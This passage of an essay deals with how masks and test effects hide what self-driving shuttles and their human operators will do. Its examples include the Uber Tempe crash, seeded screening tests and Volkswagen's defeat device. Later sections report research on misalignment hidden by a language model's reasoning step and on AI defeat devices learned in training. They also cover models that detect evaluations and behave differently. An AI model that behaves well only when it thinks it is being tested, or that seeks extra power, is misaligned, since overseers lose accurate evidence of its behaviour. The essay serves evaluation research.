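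No operator was on board to brake, so this record is far better evidence about the machine than any number of supervised miles. It does not give m, the share of hazards the model handles alone, because nobody has counted the hazards the cars dealt with safely. The record also depends on where the cars drove. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the institute's reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. The cars also keep to roads the company has already mapped, a limit that analysts raised in a Quartz report (2026).

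Remote assistance may still mask some failures. Schwall and colleagues defined driverless operation as driving with no human available to do any part of the driving. This excludes a remote driver, but not a remote adviser who tells a hesitating car whether a lane is closed. An adviser would need at least a few seconds to assess the scene and reply, so advice could not save a child who runs into the road. It could help a car that has stopped at a strange arrangement of cones, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that the cars keep running into unexpected situations they have no script for. The crash record is therefore stronger evidence of how the machine itself handles sudden hazards than of how it handles puzzling ones. To measure its own ability with puzzling scenes, an assessor would need to know how often cars requested help and what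 they would have done without it.

### When the cover failed in Tempe

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when a machine relies on an operator who isn't watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber was testing its driving software on a modified Volvo. The car was travelling at about 45 mph at night on a lit road, and Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across it where there was no crossing. The times below are seconds before impact.

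- **5.6:** The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7:** The software switched between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it did not work out that she was crossing the road.
- **2.6:** It reclassified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane.
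- **1.5:** It classified her as "other" again, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her.
- **1.2:** It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency.
- **0.2:** It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.
- **0.02:** The operator turned the steering wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked after the impact.

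Between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the software did nothing, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause in any emergency that called for hard braking, to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make it less severe. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the system failed first in receptivity, because for over four seconds it did not recognise a person crossing the road, and then in reactivity, because it recognised an emergency and did not act on it.

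The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. An assessor who tested the car with a person driving would have been testing it with a safety system that was off whenever the software drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

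Uber's design therefore left emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

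Uber's record before the crash would have reassured an assessor. Its test cars had travelled the same route about 50,000 times. Its records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents. Other vehicles hit the test cars in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian. Yet the software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and operators told investigators they routinely met such people. Attentive operators had probably been braking for pedestrians, or the pedestrians had been getting out of the way. The software could also predict a crossing if it consistently classified someone as a pedestrian. Replaying the operators' takeovers could have helped to separate these explanations.

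After the crash, Uber changed the software and simulated the same scene. The new version detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber made the changes after studying this crash, the simulation shows that its engineers fixed a known fault, but it is little evidence about faults they had not yet found.

### Spares that hide dead parts

Engineers had met the same problem long before self-driving cars, in systems with backup parts. If the starter motor on a hospital's standby generator fails in March, the fault has no effect until the mains fail in November. If three computers on an aircraft vote on each command and one breaks, the other two outvote it and the aircraft flies normally, but a second failure could now be disastrous. Engineers call this fault masking, because the system keeps working and nobody notices that it has lost its backup.

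The usual remedy is to test each part on a schedule, with the others disconnected. How often to test depends on how quickly hidden faults build up. If a part fails at a constant rate λ and someone tests it at intervals of T, repairing it if necessary, then a fault will on average have been present for about half an interval when the next test finds it. The chance that the part is dead when needed is therefore approximately

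λT / 2,

as long as λT is small. For a generator that fails once in ten years on average, λ is 0.1 per year. With a yearly test, the chance that it is dead when the mains fail is about 5 per cent, and with a monthly test it is about 0.4 per cent. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance is about 63 per cent by the end.

Testing a spare can miss faults or cause them. Starting a hospital's backup generator for a minute without connecting the equipment doesn't show that it can carry the load. A technician may also close a fuel valve for the test and forget to reopen it, which disables the generator. Engineers therefore test under realistic loads and check afterwards that everything is back in its normal state. In systems where computers vote, they also log every disagreement, because a computer that is repeatedly outvoted is probably broken.

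The shuttle needs a similar log. Whenever the operator brakes and the model has issued no command, someone should find out whether braking was necessary. A model that rarely fails can also mask an operator who has stopped paying attention.

The formula does not apply directly to a driving model, which doesn't wear out like a starter motor and can fail for dark crates while working for everything else. The model's behaviour changes when the company updates the software, moves a camera or opens a new route, so the assessor should repeat the test after each such change as well as on fixed dates, using the hazards the model is most likely to miss.

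In Tempe, several backups were missing at once. The Volvo's emergency braking was off, Uber's software was suppressing its own emergency braking, and about five months earlier the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. Supervisors could have checked the remaining operator's attention on video, but rarely did. Each gap could go unnoticed as long as something else prevented a crash.

### A mask inside the machine

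A machine's dispositions can be masked even in a test with no humans involved, because one part of the machine can hide what another part would do. For example, some language models, the technology behind chatbots, can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and whoever runs the model can usually shorten this step or turn it off to save time and money.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning can hide the effects of harmful training. Kaplan further trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, making a different share of the answers subtly harmful for each copy, from none to all. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

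Kaplan then asked each copy 180 questions about whether it would take more resources, access or influence than its task needed. The questions were six paraphrases of each of 30 basic questions. A separate model classified the answers, counting an answer as aligned only if it declined the extra resources. Kaplan measured how much lower each copy's share of aligned answers was than that of the copy trained only on correct advice, and asked the same questions with reasoning on and off. The copies also answered 240 medical questions that had not been in their training.

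| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (percentage points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (percentage points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

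When three-quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model passed with its reasoning on. Its score fell by 1.2 points, which was within the noise, and Kaplan could rule out a fall of more than about 3 points. With its reasoning off, the same model's score fell by 30.4 points. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning step, fell by 18.6 points after the same training.

Measurements of the Qwen model's internal activity agreed with the results for reasoning off. At a 75 per cent harmful share, the internal signal linked to power-seeking had moved 71 per cent of the way to its position in the fully harmful copy. This signal is hard to interpret on its own, because training on correct advice alone had moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content did, without making the answers less aligned.

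A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment, again with a 75 per cent harmful share, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word). When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence, the fall was about 15 points, compared with 23 without filler in the same run, though this result is less certain. Fewer than 2 per cent of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer.

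Only some of Kaplan's explanations support describing the reasoning as a mask, even though the trained weights, the causal basis of the model's answers, stay the same. The reasoning may give the model's original safety training a chance to override the new tendency, which would make it a mask in the full sense. Alternatively, because the training examples contained no reasoning, they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. The model would then have two dispositions with different triggers, and neither would be masked. Kaplan suggests training on the same answers with reasoning included, to find out whether the effect disappears. Reasoning also pushes every copy towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to detect, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

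Handfield and Bird hold that a lasting part of a thing can't mask that thing's own disposition, so they would say that the model with its reasoning always on lacks the harmful tendency. But few models will always have reasoning on, so an assessor who certifies one has to specify which reasoning setting was tested. The token limit matters too. In the main experiments, when a reply ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, Kaplan discarded it and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this hid some of the change, because the change seemed to show most in the longest chains of reasoning.

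The study used two small models and deliberately harmful training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other systems. Its design, which puts the same questions to the same trained model with one internal step switched on and off, can still be used on them. If the shuttle's software reasoned about unfamiliar objects when it had time, an assessor should test it with a crate that appears 30 metres ahead and again with one that appears 12 metres ahead, when it may not have time to reason.

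## Testing the operator, and what the test does to the operator

If the company plans to keep an operator aboard the shuttle, the assessor has to measure the operator's catch rate. The catch rate is also a disposition, and ordinary work reveals it only slowly.

Suppose the model misses one hazard a week. To estimate a catch rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 points either way, the assessor needs roughly 90 failures. Collecting them would take nearly two years, and the shuttle would hit something in about 36 of those failures. Assessors therefore stage failures, which can make the operator more alert than usual.

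### What moves the catch rate

People who watch for rare events tend to notice fewer of them as time passes. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the 1940s with volunteers who watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it means that a test's result can depend on when in the shift the operator is tested. Suppose an operator catches 80 per cent of failures in the first hour of a four-hour shift and 50 per cent in the other three. If failures are spread evenly, the catch rate for the shift is 57.5 per cent, but an assessor who rides along for the first hour will measure 80 per cent.

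Short tests also tend to have other features that keep people alert. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a modified car, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden person drove while the participants acted as users of a system that drives by itself in traffic jams. They were allowed to take their eyes off the road until the system asked them to take over, but they generally kept watching it. The researchers chose experts to get a benchmark of good supervision, which the experiment provides. It is weak evidence about ordinary operators, because the drives were short and the participants had to describe their thoughts and observations aloud, which is hard to do without looking at the road.

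Attention also takes time to recover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watched the road as much as they do in normal driving. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle covers 75 metres in 15 seconds. They also cite an analysis of 129 studies, which found that drivers took over faster when they had no handheld device and when the alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. But the shuttle's model can't alert the operator to a crate it has not detected. The operator has to notice unprompted both the crate and that the shuttle isn't slowing down.

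Trust can delay that second step. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or fails to report, at the expense of other evidence. An operator who would brake for a dark shape when driving may hesitate when the model carries on, because they assume it has detected the object and classified it as harmless. That assumption is reasonable for most objects, since the model is usually right, but it fails for dark crates because the model behaves the same way whether or not one is in the road.

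Some evidence suggests that people search differently when a machine is searching too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with software that marks possible polyps (small growths in the bowel) on a doctor's screen during a camera examination. The doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the software was running. This doesn't show that they missed more polyps, since the software may have made some of the searching unnecessary.

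To measure how much the model's presence matters, an assessor could give the same operator the same hazards twice, once while driving and once while supervising a model that ignores them. If the operator brakes for 90 of 100 crates when driving and 60 when supervising, supervising lowers the braking rate by 30 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from boredom rather than trust, and the comparison can't separate the two. Workload also matters, since an operator who is giving a passenger directions has less attention for the road. An assessor can't measure that effect in an empty shuttle.

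### Why rare failures are easier to miss

Even a rested and attentive person misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this effect in 2005, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe how hard it has been to correct. Later researchers tried making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, but neither method removed the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have raised miss rates from about 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent solely by making targets rarer.

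Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which targets were rare and one in which about half the trials contained a target. They separated two possible causes, *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it shifted the criterion towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published.

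If the same holds in the shuttle, an operator who misses crates may still be able to see them. After a hundred dark shapes that turned out to be shadows or patches of tar, the operator needs more evidence before judging that the next one is a crate. Neither an eyesight test nor a test in which every second shape was a crate would reveal the problem.

Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts when people were told after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. They describe an experiment with road hazards in which rarity caused extra misses only when people received feedback. A shuttle operator gets this kind of feedback continually, because each time the shuttle passes safely over a shadow, the operator learns there was no need to brake.

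The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe selected 100 mammograms, 50 with confirmed cancers and 50 without. Over nine months they added these, under fictitious names, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, in which half the cases had cancer and they knew it was a study.

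The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the test session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six radiologists in the session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms were more common in the session, at 27 per cent against 20, but the difference could be due to chance.

The two phases differed in more than rarity. In the test session, no patient's treatment depended on the answer, and the radiologists read the cases in one sitting. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists were probably more motivated in real work, which would have reduced the gap. Suppose the shuttle's model handles 90 per cent of hazards and its operator misses the model's failures at the radiologists' rates. An assessor relying on the test session would expect 12 unhandled hazards in 1,000,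 but ordinary service would produce 30.

How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of game trials. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. An operator who often brakes for cyclists may therefore still be unready for a crate if crates rarely appear.

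### How a seeded test works

A seeded error is a fault or target that a tester places in the work to see whether the operator notices it. Airports have the best-established version, called threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe. It works like this:

1. The system stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs.
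2. While a screener is working, it occasionally merges one of them into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, adjusting colour and brightness to suit the surrounding items.
3. The screener inspects the image and decides whether the bag contains a threat.
4. The system tells a screener who reports the item that it was a projection.
5. It records the answer and calculates the screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats that the screener found.

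At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the average hit rate was 88 per cent.

A seeded test in the shuttle needs a real object and a failure certain to happen. On a run that carries only staff, an assistant places a foam crate in the lane, and the engineers set the software to ignore it. The operator can see the crate from 25 metres away. A separate automatic brake stops the shuttle if the operator has not braked by the time the crate is 8 metres away, so at 5 metres per second the operator has 3.4 seconds to act. The assessor must score whether the operator pressed the brake pedal in time, because the automatic brake masks the collisions that would otherwise reveal a miss. Operators who know about the automatic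 brake may rely on it.

Forty such trials give only a rough estimate. If the operator catches 30 of the 40 crates, the estimate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 60 to 86 per cent.

The seeds also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, and the screeners judged about a third unrealistic. In some, the item seemed to pass through another object or lay at an implausible angle. In others, the scenario made no sense, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a threat in a bag. The oddity of such an image can act as a mimic, because a screener who reports a gun that seems to float above the tray gives the right answer without having shown any ability to find a hidden one.

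Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates for projected threats probably overstate how well screeners find real ones. They think the rates are still useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test. Similarly, a test that always places a clean foam crate after the same bend might show which of two operators is better, but not how good either is.

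### Seeding as a reverse fink

Seeding makes targets more common, and people are better at finding things they see often. Seeding can therefore act as a reverse fink, giving the operator a readiness they lacked before the test.

The experiments by Becker and colleagues isolate this effect. In the first, students looked for a letter T among Ls. An ordinary block had 250 trials, 25 of them with a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in another 50 trials, all with a T, and circled the letter in red after each one. This raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. The researchers then scored only the original 250 trials. Students found more of the targets in these than they did without the additions, so the added trials had changed how they searched for the original targets.

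A later experiment tested whether the feedback was responsible. Eighty-one students looked for either a T or an O, and one of these letters appeared in 80 per cent of the seeded trials. About half the students received feedback on the seeds. Overall, seeding raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent. For the letter seeded more often, the share rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent, and it rose even without feedback. For the letter seeded less often, the rise from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent could have been due to chance. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeding works mainly by making targets seem more common.

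The benefit was narrow, since people got no better at finding the other letter when every seed was the same one. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers seeded most, so a student who kept meeting seeded Os inspected more Qs. If the shuttle's assessor seeds only foam crates, the operator may become quicker to notice crates but no quicker to notice an open manhole. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the operator's catch rate for crates on ordinary days, and it would be weak evidence about manholes on any day.

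Whether the improvement counts as an error depends on how long the seeding will last. If the company plans to seed crates for as long as the service runs, the extra readiness is part of the system passengers will ride in, and the assessor should include it. Airports use projected threats this way. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, and screeners found their work more engaging. If the company seeds crates for a month before a licence application and then stops, the assessor has measured an operator who will soon be less ready.

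Seeding can increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also made them report more targets that weren't there. False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent in the experiments by Becker and colleagues, where the letters were easy to tell apart. A shadow and a dark crate at dusk are harder to tell apart, and needless hard braking can hurt a standing passenger. The assessor should therefore count unnecessary stops as well as detected targets.

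### Why laboratory scores can mislead in either direction

The effects described so far make people look better in tests than they are at work, but a laboratory can also make them look worse. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists rate mammograms they had read earlier in the clinic, mixed with others none of them had read there. The researchers compared the recommendations to call women back for further tests with those made in the clinic for the same mammograms. On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another.

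This seems to conflict with the finding of Evans and colleagues that radiologists missed fewer cancers in a test session. But Evans and colleagues focused on missed cancers, while Gur and colleagues assessed both the cancers that radiologists recalled and the healthy women they correctly left alone. A session full of cancers can lower the criterion for recall, so that radiologists miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women, and still perform worse overall. The artificial setting may also add errors of its own, since nothing depends on the answer. Similarly, frequent crates in a simulator session could make shuttle operators quicker to brake, and the lack of real danger could make them careless. An assessor can't correct a simulator score by subtracting a standard amount, because the direction of the error is unknown until someone compares the same operators in the simulator and at work.

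### When the machine covers for the operator

The model can mask the operator's weakness just as the operator masks the model's, and a better model masks it for longer. Suppose the shuttle meets one hazard a day and the model handles 999 in 1,000. The operator is needed about once in three years, and until then an operator who has stopped watching the road will have the same clean record as one who never looks away.

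Long reliance on a machine may also remove the skill itself, whereas a masked skill would still be there if the machine failed. To tell whether a skill is masked or lost, someone has to observe the person working without the machine, as researchers have done in colonoscopy, the camera examination of the large bowel. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous.

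Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence in 2025. According to the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

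Critics point out that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country. Detection could have fallen because of the season, a change in the patients or an existing trend. Between 2021 and 2025, Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics in which each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Polish study (2025) | Norwegian trial (2026) |
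|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | While doctors used AI on other patients | After the clinics withdrew the AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | Not included | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

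Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. While the AI was running, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose to 39.5 per cent, but the experienced doctors' rate did not improve. Six of the 13 doctors did worse in the second period without AI than in the first, five did better and two stayed about the same.

The trial doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors' results are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Several inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved with practice over the roughly two years the trial took them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if unaided performance drops while people are using AI for other patients and recovers once they stop.

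That possibility matters for the shuttle because its operators will keep working with the model. An assessor who withdrew the model for a month and then tested the operators' driving might find that their skills had returned. Neither study measured how often doctors notice polyps that the AI misses while it is running, which is the equivalent of the catch rate. A person can keep the skill of finding polyps, or of braking for crates, and still fail to use it when a machine seems to be handling the task.

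### Measuring the operator on an ordinary day

Assessors can reduce these distortions, but each method has drawbacks. The most obvious method is to stop announcing the seeds. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues studied had consented to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case during ordinary work. To hide the cases, the researchers had to invent identities and medical histories and keep the cases out of the official records. In a shuttle, a hidden test is also harder to run safely, and operators who discover one will warn their colleagues. Even if a seed is perfectly hidden, operators who have agreed to unannounced tests may watch the road more closely every day.

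Placing seeds at roughly the natural rate avoids making hazards seem common, but it produces very little data. Each radiologist read only about eight of the inserted cases, of which perhaps four had cancer. Someone who finds 70 per cent of cancers has a 24 per cent chance of finding all four. Evans and colleagues also could not control which radiologist read which case, so they treated the whole group as a single observer. A group score can hide an operator who misses everything. If nine operators each catch 80 per cent of failures and a tenth catches none, the group still catches 72 per cent.

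As a compromise, the assessor can seed crates at several rates, such as eight a month, then four, then two, and see whether the catch rate falls. The assessor can then estimate the catch rate at the natural frequency. This estimate is weakest for very rare targets, where it matters most, because Caruso and colleagues found few experiments with targets on fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and the results for ultra-rare items suggest that detection can collapse below that level.

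Measures from ordinary work need no seeds. A camera can record how much of the time the operator looks at the road, and the vehicle log shows how early the operator brakes for real hazards. But these measures are indirect. In the eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, people missed some targets because they never looked at them and others because they looked without recognising them, and a gaze record would show only the first kind of miss. Cameras also intrude on operators' privacy and can change what they do. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people found more targets when researchers filmed them. If the company keeps the cameras on permanently, that improvement is part of the service's normal performance, provided that it doesn't fade as operators get used to the cameras.

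The most direct way to check the test is to choose at random which shifts have seeds, then compare operators' behaviour on shifts with and without them. The ideal measure would be the catch rate for real failures, but these are too rare. To reliably distinguish a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 70, the assessor would need about 290 real failures on each kind of shift, more than five years' worth of each at one failure a week. A practical substitute is the share of time operators spend watching the road. If they watch it for 85 per cent of the time on seeded shifts and 65 per cent on the others, the seeded catch rate is probably too high, though the assessor can't tell from these figures by how much.

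The comparison can also miss a real effect, because alertness may carry over from one shift to the next. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a burst of frequent targets kept influencing people after targets became rare again. An operator who met a foam crate on Monday may still be looking for one on Tuesday, which would make the two kinds of shift look alike. Alternating whole months instead of days would reduce the carry-over, but the weather, passengers and driving software may also differ from month to month.

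## Checking whether the test changes the machine

Operators watch the road more closely when they suspect a test. Machines can also behave differently under test, and Volkswagen sold cars with software that made them do so.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel cars that detected these tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

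Laboratory tests did not reveal that Volkswagen's diesels polluted more on the road. Researchers from West Virginia University measured the cars' road emissions in 2014, and regulators then demanded an explanation. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification tests. The cheating was technically easy. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that there was only one precisely defined test, so engineers could program a car to recognise it and clean the exhaust only then.

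Volkswagen's clean results came from the car's own emissions controls working as they should, so the clean exhaust was not a mimic. It would have been one if a technician had put a filter over the exhaust pipe for the test.

The choice between the other two descriptions depends on which thing has the disposition. If it is the engine with its current calibration, the test was a reverse fink, because it gave the engine clean-running settings that it lacked on the road. Strictly, the signs of a test caused the change rather than the driving itself, as with the operator who notices a clipboard. If it is the whole car, including its software, the test changed nothing, because the car was always disposed to run cleanly on rollers and dirtily on roads. Handfield and Bird would have to describe it this way, since the software is a lasting part of the car. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) similarly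 describes a single program that works as expected only in or very near laboratory conditions.

The second description is better for most purposes because it directs the assessor to test the car in other surroundings. The first is useful to someone who can look inside the car and check which calibration is running. Regulators don't have to choose between them, because the US regulation quoted in *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) defines a defeat device as one that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can expect in normal use.

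A machine can have such a mechanism without anyone installing it. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that AI models can acquire one in training. His definition of a defeat device requires three things: an input feature that distinguishes tests from use, an undeclared change in behaviour that depends on that feature, and a better test score as a result. A model that simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs has no defeat device.

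The shuttle could acquire one by accident. Suppose engineers trained its driving model partly on recordings from a test track, where crates often appear between painted white lines. The model might learn to brake for dark shapes near white lines. It would then stop for every crate on the track but miss the same crates in the business park, even though the software was identical in both places.

### Measuring a disposition by varying the context

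If a machine's behaviour depends on its surroundings, a result from one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in others. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) build a theory of AI testing on this point in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, arguing that an AI system's capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. Capabilities vary with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation, while propensities vary with incentives, such as how urgently a user pleads for forbidden advice or whether there are signs of monitoring.

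To measure either, a tester keeps the system fixed, varies the features of the context that might matter, and records how often the behaviour occurs. The result is a function,

p(v | π, θ),

which gives the probability of behaviour v for context features π and system properties θ. The tester has to define the features and their scales before the test. Otherwise "difficult" may come to mean only "whatever this system gets wrong".

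Voudouris and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of giving a model a fixed set of questions and reporting the percentage it answers correctly. They compare that to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, into a cup of tea and reporting its temperature as 62.5 per cent because five of the eight reacted. Hotter tea would score higher, but the number depends on which indicators the tester happened to have.

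Voudouris and colleagues never discuss masks or finks, although they cite Lewis's paper on finkish dispositions. They come closest with the example of a fragile glass in a protective box. Philosophers would call the box a mask, but Voudouris and colleagues use it to argue that a tester must specify whether the subject is the glass or the glass and box together.

Their method can still handle many masks and test effects, because the tester can vary the box, or a sign of monitoring, as one more context feature. Volkswagen's car would have low emissions at one value of π and high emissions at another. Described this way, the car has one stable disposition.

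Finks are harder for the method because it depends on the system staying fixed while the context varies. This is usually a reasonable assumption for a language model, since a prompt changes what the model computes but not its trained weights, and each new conversation starts from the same model. It is less reasonable for a system that keeps notes between sessions or continues to learn, and least reasonable for a human operator, who will remember the last test.

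The method also needs a good guess about which features matter, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that AI research has no mature theory of this yet. Where a context is too dangerous to test, they suggest extrapolating from safer ones, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. That works when behaviour changes gradually or in a way the tester understands. Volkswagen's cars switched abruptly from one calibration to another, so more laboratory runs would not have predicted their emissions on the road.

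### What a model can do and what it will do

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyse capabilities with a conditional adapted from philosophers' accounts of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include how the tester words the prompt and any software around the model.

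"Tries" is a technical term here, and requires only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. A tester can check this by changing the input. Suppose a language model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question gives the same correct answer, but fails the first check. The tester discards outputs that fail and counts successes among the rest.

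Harding and Sharadin mention masking. They imagine a perfect content filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs, and conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce them, although the model and filter together lack it. The shuttle's operator masks the driving model in the same way.

The conditional needs only one suitable set of conditions, so it fits questions about danger. A regulator wants to know if any prompt can get a model to help someone build a weapon, and a poor score in a test where the model wasn't trying is no reassurance. The conditional is less useful for deciding whether a service is safe to run. Volkswagen's cars could clean their exhaust, but what mattered was whether they did so on the road. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers often need to know how frequently a model tries in practice, and they recommend measuring that too.

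Their checks can help with this second question too. A car's exhaust needs cleaning whether the car is on rollers or on a road. If its emissions change when the tester moves it from one to the other and changes nothing else, the clean result in the laboratory was not a response to that need.

### Detecting a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model may have it and still behave the same in both. Let d₁ be the share of tests that the model takes for tests, d₂ the share of real uses that it mistakes for tests, and g the amount by which taking a situation for a test changes the rate of some behaviour, such as refusing a request. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

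difference between test and use = (d₁ − d₂) × g.

The difference between a model's behavior in tests and in real use is zero if the model detects every test but doesn't react to them. It is also zero if the model would react strongly to a test it detected but can't tell tests from real use. Most studies measure only detection or only reaction.

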